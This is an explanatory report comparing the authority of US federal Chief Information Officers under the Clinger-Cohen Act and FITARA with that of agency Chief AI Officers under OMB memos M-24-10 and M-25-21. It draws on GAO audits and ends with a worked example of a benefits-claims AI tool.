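# The Clinger-Cohen Act's Chief Information Officers as a precedent for federal Chief AI Officers

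## What did the Clinger-Cohen Act ask Chief Information Officers to do?

A Chief Information Officer (CIO) is the official responsible for information and information technology (IT) across a US federal agency. Congress gave the post its name and much of its work in the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996. The CIO is the nearest precedent for the Chief AI Officer, which the White House told agencies to appoint in 2024. Both times, the government put one senior official in charge of a technology that every part of an agency buys and uses.

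Two bodies outside the agencies oversee this work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews agencies' budget requests and issues binding management memos to them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which was called the General Accounting Office in the 1990s, audits agencies for Congress. The stricter rules for CIOs apply to 24 large departments and agencies, known as CFO Act agencies because the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 lists them.

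Large departments usually contain several organizations, called bureaus in the general sense whatever their official titles. Examples include the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in the Treasury, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the Department of Transportation, and the National Weather Service in Commerce. The Congressional Research Service, in *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)* (2024), points out that bureaus do most of a department's work with the public and may build their own support offices to suit that work. Many have their own budgets, and many have a "bureau CIO" who is not the department's CIO.

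### The senior official of 1980

The Chief Information Officer's role predates the title. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 told each agency head to designate a "senior official" who would report directly to the head and carry out the agency's duties in federal information policy. Congress was then mostly concerned that agencies demanded too much paperwork from businesses and individuals and poorly managed what they collected. When Congress rewrote the law in 1995, IT was one of seven areas of responsibility it set out, along with others such as paperwork control, statistics, records and privacy.

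A separate law, the Brooks Act of 1965, concentrated the purchase of computers in the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2002 overview, *Government Information Technology Management*, the law's supporters wanted bulk discounts and feared that scattered federal orders were helping one manufacturer gain a monopoly. Agencies that wanted to buy their own computers needed GSA to delegate the authority. By 1995, according to Washington Technology's *Senate Stalks GSA, Brooks Act*, the average technology purchase took 49 months, long enough for a computer to be out of date on delivery.

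### "Computer Chaos"

The push for a new law came from Senator William Cohen of Maine, the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee that oversaw government management. Brubaker (2005), the subcommittee's former Republican staff director, recalls in *Before Clinger-Cohen, there was Chaos* that Cohen's staff began looking into computer purchasing in early 1992. The staff published "Computer Chaos: Billions Wasted Buying Federal Computer Systems" on October 12, 1994.

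The report drew together reviews by GAO and the agencies' own inspectors general. Nextgov's *Is government 'computer chaos' over?* (1999) lists the modernization projects that Cohen's staff found especially troubled: tax systems at the IRS, air traffic control at the FAA, a forecasting system at the National Weather Service, and automated accounting at the Pentagon. The staff concluded that agencies planned badly and that the buying process made the government pay more for less. They wanted agencies to rethink how they worked before automating anything, keep projects to a manageable size, and halt all major purchases until someone had reviewed them against those standards.

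In February 1995, GAO's *Tax Systems Modernization* reported that the IRS had spent almost $2 billion over eight years for marginal improvements. The FAA's attempt to replace its core control systems all at once cost more than $2.6 billion before it ended in 1994. CIO Insight's *Three Big Government IT Projects That Struggled* cites a GAO estimate that $1.5 billion of that was a complete loss.

The Pentagon's Corporate Information Management program is the most instructive case for the later history of CIOs. From 1989 its backers promised savings of more than $70 billion over seven years, largely from merging duplicate payroll, procurement and other systems across the armed services. Cohen's report judged the effort a failure and warned that defense budgets already counted on its "phantom savings". In Government Executive's *A Vision Too Grand* (1996), Mickey McDermott, an assistant director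 at GAO, said that every service had wanted to keep its own systems. He said the services "really control the money", while the Office of the Secretary of Defense "had no real authority" to make them follow the plan.

McDermott was talking only about the Pentagon, whose services are far more independent than most bureaus. But the other troubled projects on Cohen's list were also below the department level, at the IRS, the FAA and the Weather Service. To prevent the next failure, an official at the top of a department would have to intervene in a bureau.

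"Computer Chaos" was a partisan staff document. Brubaker says openly that it was meant to start a campaign, and that federal IT managers largely ignored it. But its diagnosis was close to that of the government's own auditors and buyers. GAO noted in 1995 that GSA had suspended purchasing authority for $6.8 billion of new systems and put another $7 billion on a watch list.

Less than a month after the report came out, Republicans won both houses of Congress. Cohen became chairman of the subcommittee, and Representative Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who had guarded the Brooks Act, lost his seat. Cohen's staff had planned to amend that law but, Brubaker writes, now decided to repeal it.

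### From the bill to the Act

Cohen introduced his bill on June 20, 1995, with Democrat Carl Levin as co-sponsor. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), he put the government's IT budget at $27 billion a year and said he wanted to turn IT "from a technical issue to a management issue". CIOs would hold top positions in government.

The CIO in that bill would have had more power than the one Congress eventually created. The CIO would have administered the agency head's information functions, "including the acquisition functions", and could have held no duties unrelated to information management, with exemptions for the Pentagon and the CIA. Agency heads would have had to terminate any IT purchase that ran more than 50 percent over its cost goal or 50 percent behind schedule, or that met less than half of its performance goals. The bill also placed a Chief Information Officer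 of the United States inside OMB, above the agency CIOs. Every high-risk program would have needed that officer's advance approval.

Cohen dropped the national post first, and by August 1995 he had moved his proposal into the annual defense bill without it. Route Fifty's *Hill holds off on IT reforms until autumn* (1995) interpreted the change as a concession to critics, who complained that the bill merely moved the oversight bureaucracy from one agency to another. Washington Technology reported a related fear that one office with purchasing power over the whole government would become a bottleneck. The final law also omits the automatic terminations and instead requires agency heads to identify, in a planning document, major purchases that have "significantly deviated" from their goals.

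President Clinton signed the law on February 10, 1996, and it took effect that August. Cohen's part was Division E of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1996, titled the Information Technology Management Reform Act. Division D, the Federal Acquisition Reform Act, came from a bill by Representative William Clinger and dealt with government purchasing in general. The appropriations law for fiscal year 1997 renamed the two divisions together as the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996. The name formally covers both divisions, but people who work in federal IT usually mean only Cohen's.

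### The duties

The *Information Technology Management Reform Act* (1996) repealed the Brooks Act's central purchasing system and left each agency to buy its own technology. It created the CIO by replacing "senior official" with "Chief Information Officer" throughout the Paperwork Reduction Act. The CIO therefore inherited all the senior official's duties, including records and paperwork, and reported directly to the agency head, as the senior official had. The Act then added the IT duties.

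Section 11315 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code now lists those duties in two tiers. In every executive agency, the CIO is responsible for "providing advice and other assistance" to the agency head and other senior managers, so that the agency buys technology and manages information in line with the law and the head's priorities. The CIO also develops the agency's IT architecture, an overall framework for maintaining old systems and acquiring new ones, and promotes efficient information processes, including changes to how the agency works.

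The second tier applies only to the CFO Act agencies, where the CIO must have information resources management "as that official's primary duty". This is looser than the ban on unrelated duties in Cohen's bill, because a CIO may hold a second job as long as information management remains the primary duty. The section contains no test, such as a share of working hours, for deciding whether it does.

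CIOs at these agencies must also monitor IT programs, judge them against performance measures, and advise the agency head "whether to continue, modify, or terminate a program or project". Once a year they review the workforce. They assess what knowledge and skill in information management the agency requires of its staff, check how far its executives and managers meet that standard, draw up plans for hiring and training to fill the gaps, and report progress to the head. (The Congressional Research Service dates the split between large and small agencies to the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014, known as FITARA, but these duties applied only to the CFO Act agencies from the start.)

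Capital planning is the duty that comes closest to controlling money. Cohen said in his speech that the idea was to treat IT spending like an investment portfolio. An agency must have a process for selecting its IT investments, managing them, and evaluating the results. The process must set minimum criteria for choosing between projects, including projected risk-adjusted return. It must also give senior managers independently verifiable milestones for cost, timeliness, quality and whether the system does what it should. The process has to connect with the agency's ordinary budget decisions.

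Congress assigned this process to the agency head, however, and involved the CIO indirectly. The capital planning section refers to the agency's IT responsibilities under the Paperwork Reduction Act, now in Title 44 of the Code, and that act has the CIO carry them out on the head's behalf. A CIO might run the whole process in one department and only contribute papers to it in another, depending on what the head delegated.

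### Advice and approval

The CIO also shares responsibility for the rest of the job with the agency head and program officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, the responsibilities in both titles ultimately rest with the agency head, who must delegate some of them to the CIO. Title 44 also makes the officials who run each program "responsible and accountable" for the information resources that support it.

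The Act gave its strongest financial tools to OMB. To hold an agency head accountable, OMB's director can recommend a cut in the agency's IT request, reduce the installments in which the agency receives its appropriated money, or restrict the funds in other ways. The section that creates the CIO gives that officer no comparable power over a bureau: no say over its budget request, no authority to sign its contracts and no part in choosing its CIO. The members of Congress who settled the final text expected that agencies might appoint CIOs for their major bureaus, but they did not specify how those CIOs should relate to the agency's CIO. A bureau that controlled its own IT funds before 1996 could therefore keep controlling them.

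In one small exception, the Act allowed the Secretary of Commerce to let agency heads waive binding federal computer standards, and an agency head could delegate that power only to the CIO. The CIO could therefore hold real decision-making power, but only over technical standards and only if both the Secretary and the agency head agreed to delegate it.

How much authority Congress thought it was giving CIOs is open to argument. The conference report that accompanied the law lists two separate tasks: giving the agency head information and advice, and ensuring that the agency manages and acquires IT as the law requires. A reader of the report could expect CIOs to enforce the law. But the statute combines these tasks, so that the CIO gives advice *in order to* ensure compliance. That wording makes the CIO an adviser, at least for IT. For the older information duties in Title 44, the CIO is responsible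 for ensuring that the agency complies.

The difference between advising and approving matters most when people disagree. Suppose a bureau's new payment system is a year late and the CIO concludes that the department should stop it. Under the 1996 Act, the CIO can only advise the secretary, who may agree, side with the head of the bureau, or put the matter off. The bureau can keep spending until the secretary acts, so delay helps the bureau. If the bureau instead needed the CIO's approval for its next contract, the project would wait until the CIO signed or the secretary intervened.

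An advisory CIO therefore depends heavily on access to the agency head and on the head's interest in computers, which is why the direct reporting line of 1980 mattered so much. There was a reasonable case for keeping the role advisory, since agency heads answer for their agencies' missions as well as their technology, and a CIO with a veto could stall a program the public needs for reasons that matter only to the IT office. Even Cohen's stronger bill kept the CIO under the head's "authority, direction, and control". Congress did not give CIOs the power to approve IT budget requests, contracts and the appointment of bureau CIOs until it passed FITARA in 2014, and then only at the CFO Act agencies, with a weaker budget role at the Pentagon.

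## Did the CIOs get the authority the law described?

CIOs mostly did not get the authority the law described, and they had the least control over money held by bureaus. GAO audited the position in 2004, 2011 and 2018. The CIO's role was advisory until Congress changed the law between the second and third audits, so agencies that denied their CIOs a veto at the time of the first two were not breaking the law. Those audits still show how CIOs fared without one.

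### The first two audits

GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2004) surveyed and then interviewed the CIOs of 27 departments and agencies, including the three military services, about 13 areas of work. All 27 were responsible for five of these areas, including information security and investment planning. Fewer than ten were responsible for statistical policy or for freedom of information requests, although the law assigned both to the CIO. Most CIOs were comfortable with this, and a few former technology executives called some of the older information duties distractions.

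Nineteen of the 27 CIOs reported to the agency head, as the law required. Eight of those 19 also answered to another senior executive for daily operations.

The more worrying result was how briefly CIOs stayed. Permanent CIOs who had left since the 1996 Act had served a median of 23 months, and only about 35 percent had lasted three years. When GAO asked current CIOs and former executives how long a CIO needed to be effective, the most common answer was three to five years. Some cited the budget cycle, since a new CIO has to get priorities into the agency's budget request and then Congress has to fund them.

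Seven years later, GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2011) covered 30 CIOs, including three added from small independent agencies. Seventeen reported to the agency head, though 28 said they had adequate access to that person. Median tenure had barely changed, at 25 months. Fourteen CIOs held at least one other post, and one held five jobs in all. GAO called this contrary to the law. That reading is stricter than the words "primary duty" require, since 11 of the 14 said being CIO was still their main job.

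This time GAO also asked about control over IT spending, and only nine CIOs said that every IT investment needed their approval to enter the agency's budget. The other 21 approved only major investments or none at all. Thirteen had no power to cancel a project's funding. CIOs said that the power to approve investments would reduce the number of "rogue" systems, which their offices had never vetted, and help them catch duplicates. One agency had already given its CIO control of the entire IT budget and all the IT staff, and that CIO reported being able to make changes quickly.

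GAO nevertheless concluded that the law gave CIOs enough authority and that agencies were failing to put it into practice. Most of the CIOs agreed, although the Defense Department thought legislation might help. GAO's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the CIOs' answers about budgets, because an agency could deny its CIO the power to approve budgets and still comply with the 1996 Act. GAO wanted OMB to set deadlines and metrics for agencies, but Congress went further and rewrote the law.

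### FITARA and OMB's memo

FITARA, which became law in December 2014, requires the CFO Act agencies to give their CIOs a significant role in decisions about IT budgets and management. The CIO reviews and approves the IT budget request, IT contracts, and any request to shift IT money within an account. The CIO also approves the selection of bureau CIOs and certifies that projects are delivering working parts in stages. Only some of these powers apply at the Pentagon.

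OMB's June 2015 memo on how to apply the law, M-15-14, relaxed two of the law's requirements. The CIO could report to the agency head's deputy instead of the head, and could approve the broader plans or strategies behind contracts instead of the contracts themselves.

There was a practical reason to let CIOs report to the deputy secretary. One CIO had told GAO in 2011 that frequent meetings with the deputy gave more influence than a formal reporting line to a busy secretary would have. The change on contracts was riskier, because a CIO could approve a plan and never see the contract that followed.

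GAO later closed all three of its 2011 recommendations based on this memo, but noted that the benefits depended on agencies carrying it out.

### The 2018 audit

GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) examined whether CIOs had the authority the law described. The auditors listed 35 CIO duties from the laws and OMB's guidance, leaving out older information duties such as records and privacy. They collected policies, organization charts and job descriptions from the 24 CFO Act agencies and marked each duty as fully, partly or not addressed. They also surveyed the 24 CIOs between December 2016 and February 2017, with a deputy answering for Defense, and followed up with interviews at every agency except Defense.

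No agency's policies covered the whole role. Only 18 of the 35 duties appeared in full in the policies of at least half the agencies they applied to. Twenty-three agencies made the CIO responsible for an information security program and 21 gave the CIO a full role in selecting IT investments, but only three told the CIO to keep an inventory of data centers.

Agencies' policies were weakest on the workforce. Eighteen agencies' policies barely covered, or omitted, the CIO's part in reviewing staff skills and planning how to improve them, which had been a legal duty since 1996. OMB's guidance left out 12 of the 35 duties on GAO's list, including three of the four on the workforce, and most agencies fell short on ten of those 12. Agencies seem to have based their policies more on OMB's memos than on the statutes.

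At ten of the 24 agencies, the CIO reported to neither the head nor the deputy, which failed even OMB's looser test. The Department of Homeland Security's CIO, for example, reported to an under secretary. Agriculture replied that its CIO nevertheless met regularly with the secretary or deputy secretary.

CIOs' access to their agency heads varied a great deal. One CIO who wanted to see the agency head first had to write a briefing paper, which several people reviewed before anyone approved the meeting. Another had enough support from their agency head to cancel a troubled project and spend the money on security.

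Written policy is an imperfect measure of a CIO's role in practice. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) argued that many of its failings were gaps in documentation, because its CIO was already doing nearly all the work. Officials at most agencies made a similar point. GAO answered that CIOs had rated themselves least effective in strategic planning and workforce management, the same areas where agencies' policies were least complete.

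That overlap supports GAO's case, but it rests on CIOs' opinions of their own performance. It also doesn't show that better policies would have made them more effective, because a CIO with little influence may struggle both to get a policy written and to get the work done.

CIOs were staying longer than before. Permanent CIOs who left between 2012 and 2017 had served a median of about 32 months, and 48 percent of them had stayed at least three years. But the median was only about 20 months when acting CIOs were included. The Department of Agriculture had gone through six CIOs since 2012, and the latest was an acting CIO two months into the job.

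### How much spending did CIOs control?

In its budget instructions for fiscal year 2018, OMB asked agencies to report how much of their IT spending was under the CIO's authority. Defense refused, saying that the figures would be burdensome to collect and would misrepresent how it worked. GAO analyzed the answers from the other 23:

| Share of IT spending under the CIO's authority | Agencies |
|---|---|
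| All of it | 8 |
| Between 50 and 100 percent | 5 |
| Less than 50 percent | 10 |

By these figures, about a third of the CIOs had full authority, but seven of the eight agencies that claimed it (the top row) defined authority as the CIO *coordinating* with bureaus.

Two agencies in the bottom row also had CIOs who coordinated with bureaus, but the agencies did not count that as authority over the bureaus' spending. Agencies with the same working arrangement could therefore appear at opposite ends of the table. OMB had never fully defined the term, so the figures do not reliably show which CIOs could stop a bureau from spending. One CIO told GAO that the share under his or her control was about 5 percent.

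Seats on governance boards, which review IT projects and resources, are more concrete evidence of the CIOs' authority. Agriculture's CIO, or a stand-in, was a non-voting member of 19 of the department's 23 boards, and so could object to a bureau's project but not vote against it. At Transportation, the CIO or a stand-in was chair or a voting member of 12 of 14 boards. OMB's memo told CIOs to participate in such boards without saying whether they needed a vote, so Agriculture could argue that it had complied.

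### Did the new powers help?

CIOs themselves thought they had the authority the law described. In GAO's survey, 12 of the 24 called their legal authority a major help in managing IT, and 13 said the same of their position in the hierarchy. One said that FITARA had ended resistance from other parts of the agency and made important information about programs available. Their most common complaints were about resources: 17 cited the process of hiring and keeping staff as a major obstacle, and 14 cited money. At one agency, IT spending had grown by more than 40 percent in five years while the budget of the CIO's own office stayed flat.

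CIOs also cannot use their right to approve contracts if nobody sends them the contracts. In a separate audit in January 2018, GAO looked at actual purchases and found $4.5 billion in IT commitments that agencies had not identified as IT. Most of the agencies had not followed OMB's instruction to have their chief acquisition officers identify every IT purchase for the CIO to review. This is some of the strongest evidence in the record because it concerns what agencies did rather than their policies.

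In May 2018 the White House issued Executive Order 13833 to strengthen the CIOs' authority. The order directed 22 of the 24 agencies, all but Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to have their CIOs report directly to the agency head. It also made the CIO a member of every investment board that oversees IT and directed agency heads to have the CIO chair those boards where appropriate. GAO closed one of its 2018 recommendations to OMB based on the text of the order, which a later president could revoke.

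Congress, meanwhile, used publicity. In November 2015, House members began issuing a scorecard that graded the 24 agencies about twice a year. Harris (2022), in *Information Technology*, her testimony as a GAO director, called the scorecards effective and gave these figures:

| Measure | At the start | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies graded C or higher | 7 | 24 |
| CIOs reporting to the agency head or deputy | 12 | 16 |
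| Projects planning to deliver something every six months | 58% | 81% |
| Reported savings from reviews of IT spending | $3.4 billion | $23.5 billion |

The grades did put pressure on agencies over the reporting line. According to Federal News Network, an agency without the required structure lost a full letter grade in one round of scoring. This was apparently in May 2018, when the number of agencies with a C or better fell from 19 to 15. Even so, when every agency passed for the first time, in 2020, a third of the CIOs still did not report to the top of their agencies, as Harris pointed out in GovCIO Media's *FITARA Reaches Milestone as All Agencies Get Passing Scores for First Time*.

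The overall grades measure CIO authority less well than they might appear to. The House Oversight and Reform Committee's *COR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2020) includes a grade for "Agency CIO Authority Enhancements", but that grade depends on how many projects plan to deliver in stages. An agency could improve it by rescheduling its projects, without giving the CIO any new power.

Grades also changed with the scoring method. They fell in July 2022, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers Float FITARA Changes as Scores Get Dragged Down by Missing Data* (2022) attributes part of the drop to missing cybersecurity data and the removal of some measures. In that round, the House Oversight and Reform Committee's *COR Biannual Scorecard* (2022) gave Transportation a D+ and Agriculture a C+, although Transportation's CIO had held far more votes on governance boards than Agriculture's four years earlier. The committee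 later moved closer to measuring authority itself. MeriTalk's *FITARA Scorecard 16* reports that the 16th scorecard previewed a category for the CIO's reporting line and role in budgets and acquisitions.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from stronger CIOs. FITARA reached all the large agencies at once, which left no similar group without the new powers for comparison. Defense was exempt from some provisions, but it is too unusual to serve as a control. GAO never claimed to have settled the question. When OMB asked in 2004 whether assigning duties to a CIO led to better results, GAO replied that it had not tried to find out. The billions in reported savings are totals for whole agencies, so they don't isolate the CIOs' contribution, and about $7 billion of them came from consolidating and improving data centers.

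### The post in 2025

By August 2025, seven years after the third audit, GAO had closed its recommendations to 15 of the 24 agencies, but those to the other nine were still open. GAO had originally found 173 policy gaps at those nine agencies. According to a tally of its latest entry for each agency, 34 gaps were fully closed, 31 were partly closed and 96 had not been addressed. The other 12 no longer applied because the legal requirements behind them had expired.

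GAO can close a recommendation before the agency has finished the work. It closed the Justice Department's after the department had fully covered two missing duties and partly covered eight. The Education Department's recommendation was still open, although that department had fully covered nine.

GAO has closed its recommendations to nine of the ten agencies that had no bureau CIOs at the time of the audit, but to only six of the 14 that had them. Many of the agencies without bureau CIOs are also small, which makes policies easier to rewrite, so bureaus may not be the whole explanation. But the pattern fits the history of the post, in which department CIOs have had the most trouble where bureaus run their own technology.

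Transportation is another example of how much written policy and actual influence can differ. Its CIO could vote on most of its boards in 2018, but by February 2025 the department had fully closed only one of its 18 policy gaps. Agriculture, where the CIO mostly had no vote, had closed all 22 of its gaps by 2021.

OMB agreed in 2018 that it should define CIOs' authority over IT spending. In January 2025, it told GAO that it had planned the work but had not started it.

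In a February 2025 memo, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce, asked agencies to reclassify CIO posts reserved for career civil servants so that political appointees could fill them too. Its acting director, Charles Ezell, argued that modern CIOs make policy and are no longer neutral technicians.

In GAO's 2004 audit, CIOs and former executives disagreed about whether a CIO should be a political appointee or a career official. Some thought a political appointee would have more influence and more access to the agency head, while others thought a career official would understand the agency better. At that time political appointees served a median of 19 months and career CIOs 32. Most respondents thought three to five years was necessary, so political appointees fell well short. By 2011 the gap between the two groups had narrowed from 13 months to four,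 so the older figures are a weak guide to how long the new appointees will stay.

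## How do a Chief AI Officer's powers compare with a CIO's?

Each agency must name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to coordinate its use of AI, promote adoption and oversee the risks. CAIOs can excuse an AI system from required safeguards, a power Congress never gave CIOs. But they lack the authority CIOs gained in 2014 to approve budgets, contracts and bureau appointments. Their post is also based on an OMB memo, which a new administration can rewrite.

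### Why OMB wanted another officer

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 10.1(b) (Federal Register, 2023) gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. Each agency would have 60 days after the guidance came out to designate a CAIO with "primary responsibility" for coordinating its use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risks. CAIOs would also take on duties from two earlier orders, including a 2020 order on trustworthy AI. Order 14110 left OMB to decide their rank and whom they would report to.

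Federal CIO Clare Martorana and Conrad Stosz, the AI director in her office at OMB, wrote in *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know* (December 2023) that the CAIO would not replace the work of CIOs and similar officials but "fill the gaps that such roles were not designed to address". Their two examples were reducing discrimination by algorithms and letting people appeal when government AI harms them.

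CIOs already assess information systems for security and privacy. Martorana and Stosz described a different risk, which arises when an agency relies on an AI system's output. For example, a secure benefits system could still reject eligible applicants.

This is a good argument for giving someone the work, but a weaker one for creating a separate post. Martorana and Stosz themselves noted that many existing teams had the authority and expertise, and that an agency could give the title to a current official.

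### The post under M-24-10

On March 28, 2024, the last day the order allowed, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as memo M-24-10. At CFO Act agencies, the CAIO had to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior management corps, or hold an equivalent rank. Smaller agencies could appoint someone at GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale.

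OMB required only that the CAIO's position be high enough for regular contact with other leaders, including the deputy secretary, and did not say whom the CAIO should report to. Each CFO Act agency also had to have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Neither official was supposed to delegate the role, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year.

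M-24-10 listed 21 duties for CAIOs in three groups:

- **Coordination (ten duties).** CAIOs were to be the agency head's senior adviser on AI, keep an inventory of the agency's AI uses, write its AI strategy and compliance plan, and advise on money and staff.
- **Innovation (four duties).** They were to find good uses for AI, remove obstacles to them, promote AI's benefits and help share the agency's code and data.
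- **Risk (seven duties).** They were to run a risk management program, assess and monitor AI applications, oversee compliance, grant waivers and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

Most of these duties involved advising or working with other officials, as the CIO's duties had in 1996. The risk duties had more force because agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Only the CAIO could waive a safeguard or decide that a use on OMB's list of presumptively risky purposes did not belong there.

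OMB had weakened the post while drafting the memo. The November 2023 draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* required AI to be the CAIO's primary role at CFO Act agencies. The final memo made it *a* primary role, which allowed the CAIO to have another. OMB also added CIOs to its examples of officials who could take the post, and cut the minimum number of board meetings from four a year to two. Senator Cohen's proposed ban on unrelated duties for CIOs had been softened in much the same way before it became law.

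### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). Government Technology reported that OMB also had 60 days to revise M-24-10. The CAIO post survived the revocation because M-24-10 stayed in effect until OMB replaced it on April 3.

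The replacement, M-25-21, is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It gave agency heads 60 days to "retain or designate" a CAIO and kept the rule about access to the deputy secretary. It also kept the CAIO's seat as vice-chair but dropped the minimum number of meetings and the rule against substitutes. It cut the CAIO's list of duties from 21 to ten and no longer required AI to be a primary role. Small agencies could appoint someone at GS-14, one grade lower than before.

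OMB merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It also removed setting up controls against non-compliant AI from the CAIO's list of duties. CAIOs still oversee compliance, though, and agencies must still stop any high-impact use that lacks the safeguards.

The larger change was in who decides whether a system is safe enough. M-25-21 requires agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use. OMB encourages agencies to choose the official who is responsible for the results of the program that will use the AI. That official probably knows the work better than anyone at headquarters, and requiring a central office to approve every system could cause delays. But the same official may also be under pressure to get the system running.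 OMB addresses this with an independent reviewer from elsewhere in the agency, who sends comments to the official accepting the risk but cannot block the system.

CAIOs also lost their exclusive say over which systems are exempt from the safeguards. Under M-24-10, a bureau had to persuade the CAIO before it could skip them. Now an "appropriate agency official" can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, as long as that official notifies the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can reverse the decision at any time, but has to notice it and object.

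### Attempts to put the post into law

In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress required OMB to issue AI guidance, but the requirement that agencies have a CAIO comes only from that guidance, so OMB could drop it in the next memo.

The first bill to create the post by statute predates Biden's order. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act*, or AI LEAD Act, in July 2023. It would have established CAIOs, a council for them and agency governance boards. According to Government Executive's *Senate bill mandating agency chief AI officers gets House companion* (2024), a Senate committee approved it that month, and a Democrat and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2024. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended. (A 2025 bill also called the AI LEAD Act is about legal standards for AI products.)

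In April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). One part of the bill takes up the older proposal, with sections on agency AI officers, a council and GAO reports. The bill went to seven House committees, and LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September.

The Chief AI Officer's title may soon change. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The State Department has extended the change to official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026). But the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and does not require anyone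 to alter documents already issued (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), so the officer's powers under M-25-21 stay the same.

### The two offices side by side

The table compares the posts at CFO Act agencies. Some of the CIO's powers do not apply at the Pentagon.

| | CIO | CAIO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, chiefly the Clinger-Cohen Act and FITARA | OMB memo M-25-21 |
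| Reporting line | Agency head; OMB's 2015 memo also accepts the deputy | None specified, but regular contact with the deputy secretary |
| Primary-duty rule | Information resources management must come first | None since April 2025 |
| Budget | Approves the IT budget request | Advises the agency head and chief financial officer |
| Contracts | Approves IT contracts or the plans behind them | No approval power |
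| Bureau counterparts | Approves the choice of bureau CIOs | No say in appointments |
| Stopping a system | Can withhold approval of money or contracts, and advise the head to end a project | Can label a use high-impact and refuse or revoke a waiver; the agency must then comply or stop |
| Excusing a system | No equivalent power over AI safeguards | Can waive safeguards and exempt pilots |

The CIO has much more control than the Chief AI Officer over what an agency buys, including AI. M-25-21 doesn't change any official's existing authority, so an AI tool that counts as IT needs the same approvals as any other software.

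The CAIO is strongest in deciding how the agency may use certain systems. The CAIO can waive a required safeguard, but only after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The CAIO cannot delegate the decision, so a bureau's own staff cannot grant a waiver.

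The CAIO has a limited veto, because an agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards unless the CAIO exempts it. The 1996 Act gave CIOs no similar power. The veto covers only high-impact systems, and the CAIO cannot use it to block a system for being poor value.

### A tool to screen benefit claims

Suppose a bureau that pays disability benefits wants to buy an AI tool that reads each claim and recommends approving it, denying it or asking for more evidence. The bureau belongs to a large civilian department whose CIO and CAIO are different people.

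When a bureau wants to buy an AI tool, the CIO must approve the department's IT budget request, which includes the money for the tool, and either the contract or the plan behind it. The CAIO can advise on the spending and raise concerns at the governance board, but the bureau can buy the tool without the CAIO's signature. If the bureau describes the purchase as claims-processing services, the CIO may never see it either. GAO found in 2018 that this had happened with billions of dollars of IT.

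Next, someone has to decide whether the tool is high-impact. OMB presumes that it is if AI is a principal basis for deciding claims for critical benefits. Under M-25-21, a tool can be high-impact even when people are involved in the decision, so the bureau could not rule this out just by saying that its examiners make every decision and the tool only offers a recommendation. If examiners accept nearly every recommendation, the tool is arguably a principal basis for their decisions. A bureau official could still record that the tool is not high-impact and notify the CAIO, who could overrule that official and require the safeguards.

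The bureau could also propose a pilot of limited scale and duration, which can go ahead without the full set of safeguards only if the CAIO certifies it. The bureau must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let claimants opt in or out.

To meet those requirements, the bureau must test the tool under realistic conditions, even if the vendor will not reveal how it works. Staff can then feed it sample claims and check the results. The bureau must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the possible effects on people's rights, and have an independent reviewer look for gaps. It must train the examiners, monitor the tool in use and, where appropriate, give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

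If the bureau says it has too few staff for the human reviews, it can ask the CAIO for a waiver. A staff shortage alone might not meet the test, so the bureau would have to show that the reviews would seriously impede critical work, such as paying claims. A waiver would excuse the bureau only from OMB's rule, so claimants would keep any right of appeal they have under benefits law.

Once the assessment is complete, an official signs it to accept the risk. Under OMB's advice, the signer would probably be the manager responsible for claims, even though the CAIO runs the process. The tool also needs an authorization to operate, the security approval that every federal information system requires. OMB's rules make CIOs responsible for assessing security and privacy risks, and M-25-21 keeps that process separate from the acceptance of AI risk.

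When different people hold the two posts, the CIO and CAIO may disagree about the tool. If the CAIO wants it but the CIO refuses to approve the contract, the purchase stops, because the CAIO cannot override a power that Congress gave the CIO. If the CIO approves the contract but the CAIO finds safeguards missing and refuses a waiver, the bureau can buy the tool but cannot properly use it on claims. M-25-21 contains no procedure for settling such a dispute. The obvious place to take it is the governance board, which the deputy secretary chairs. The agency head can overrule either officer within the limits of the law and OMB's rules.

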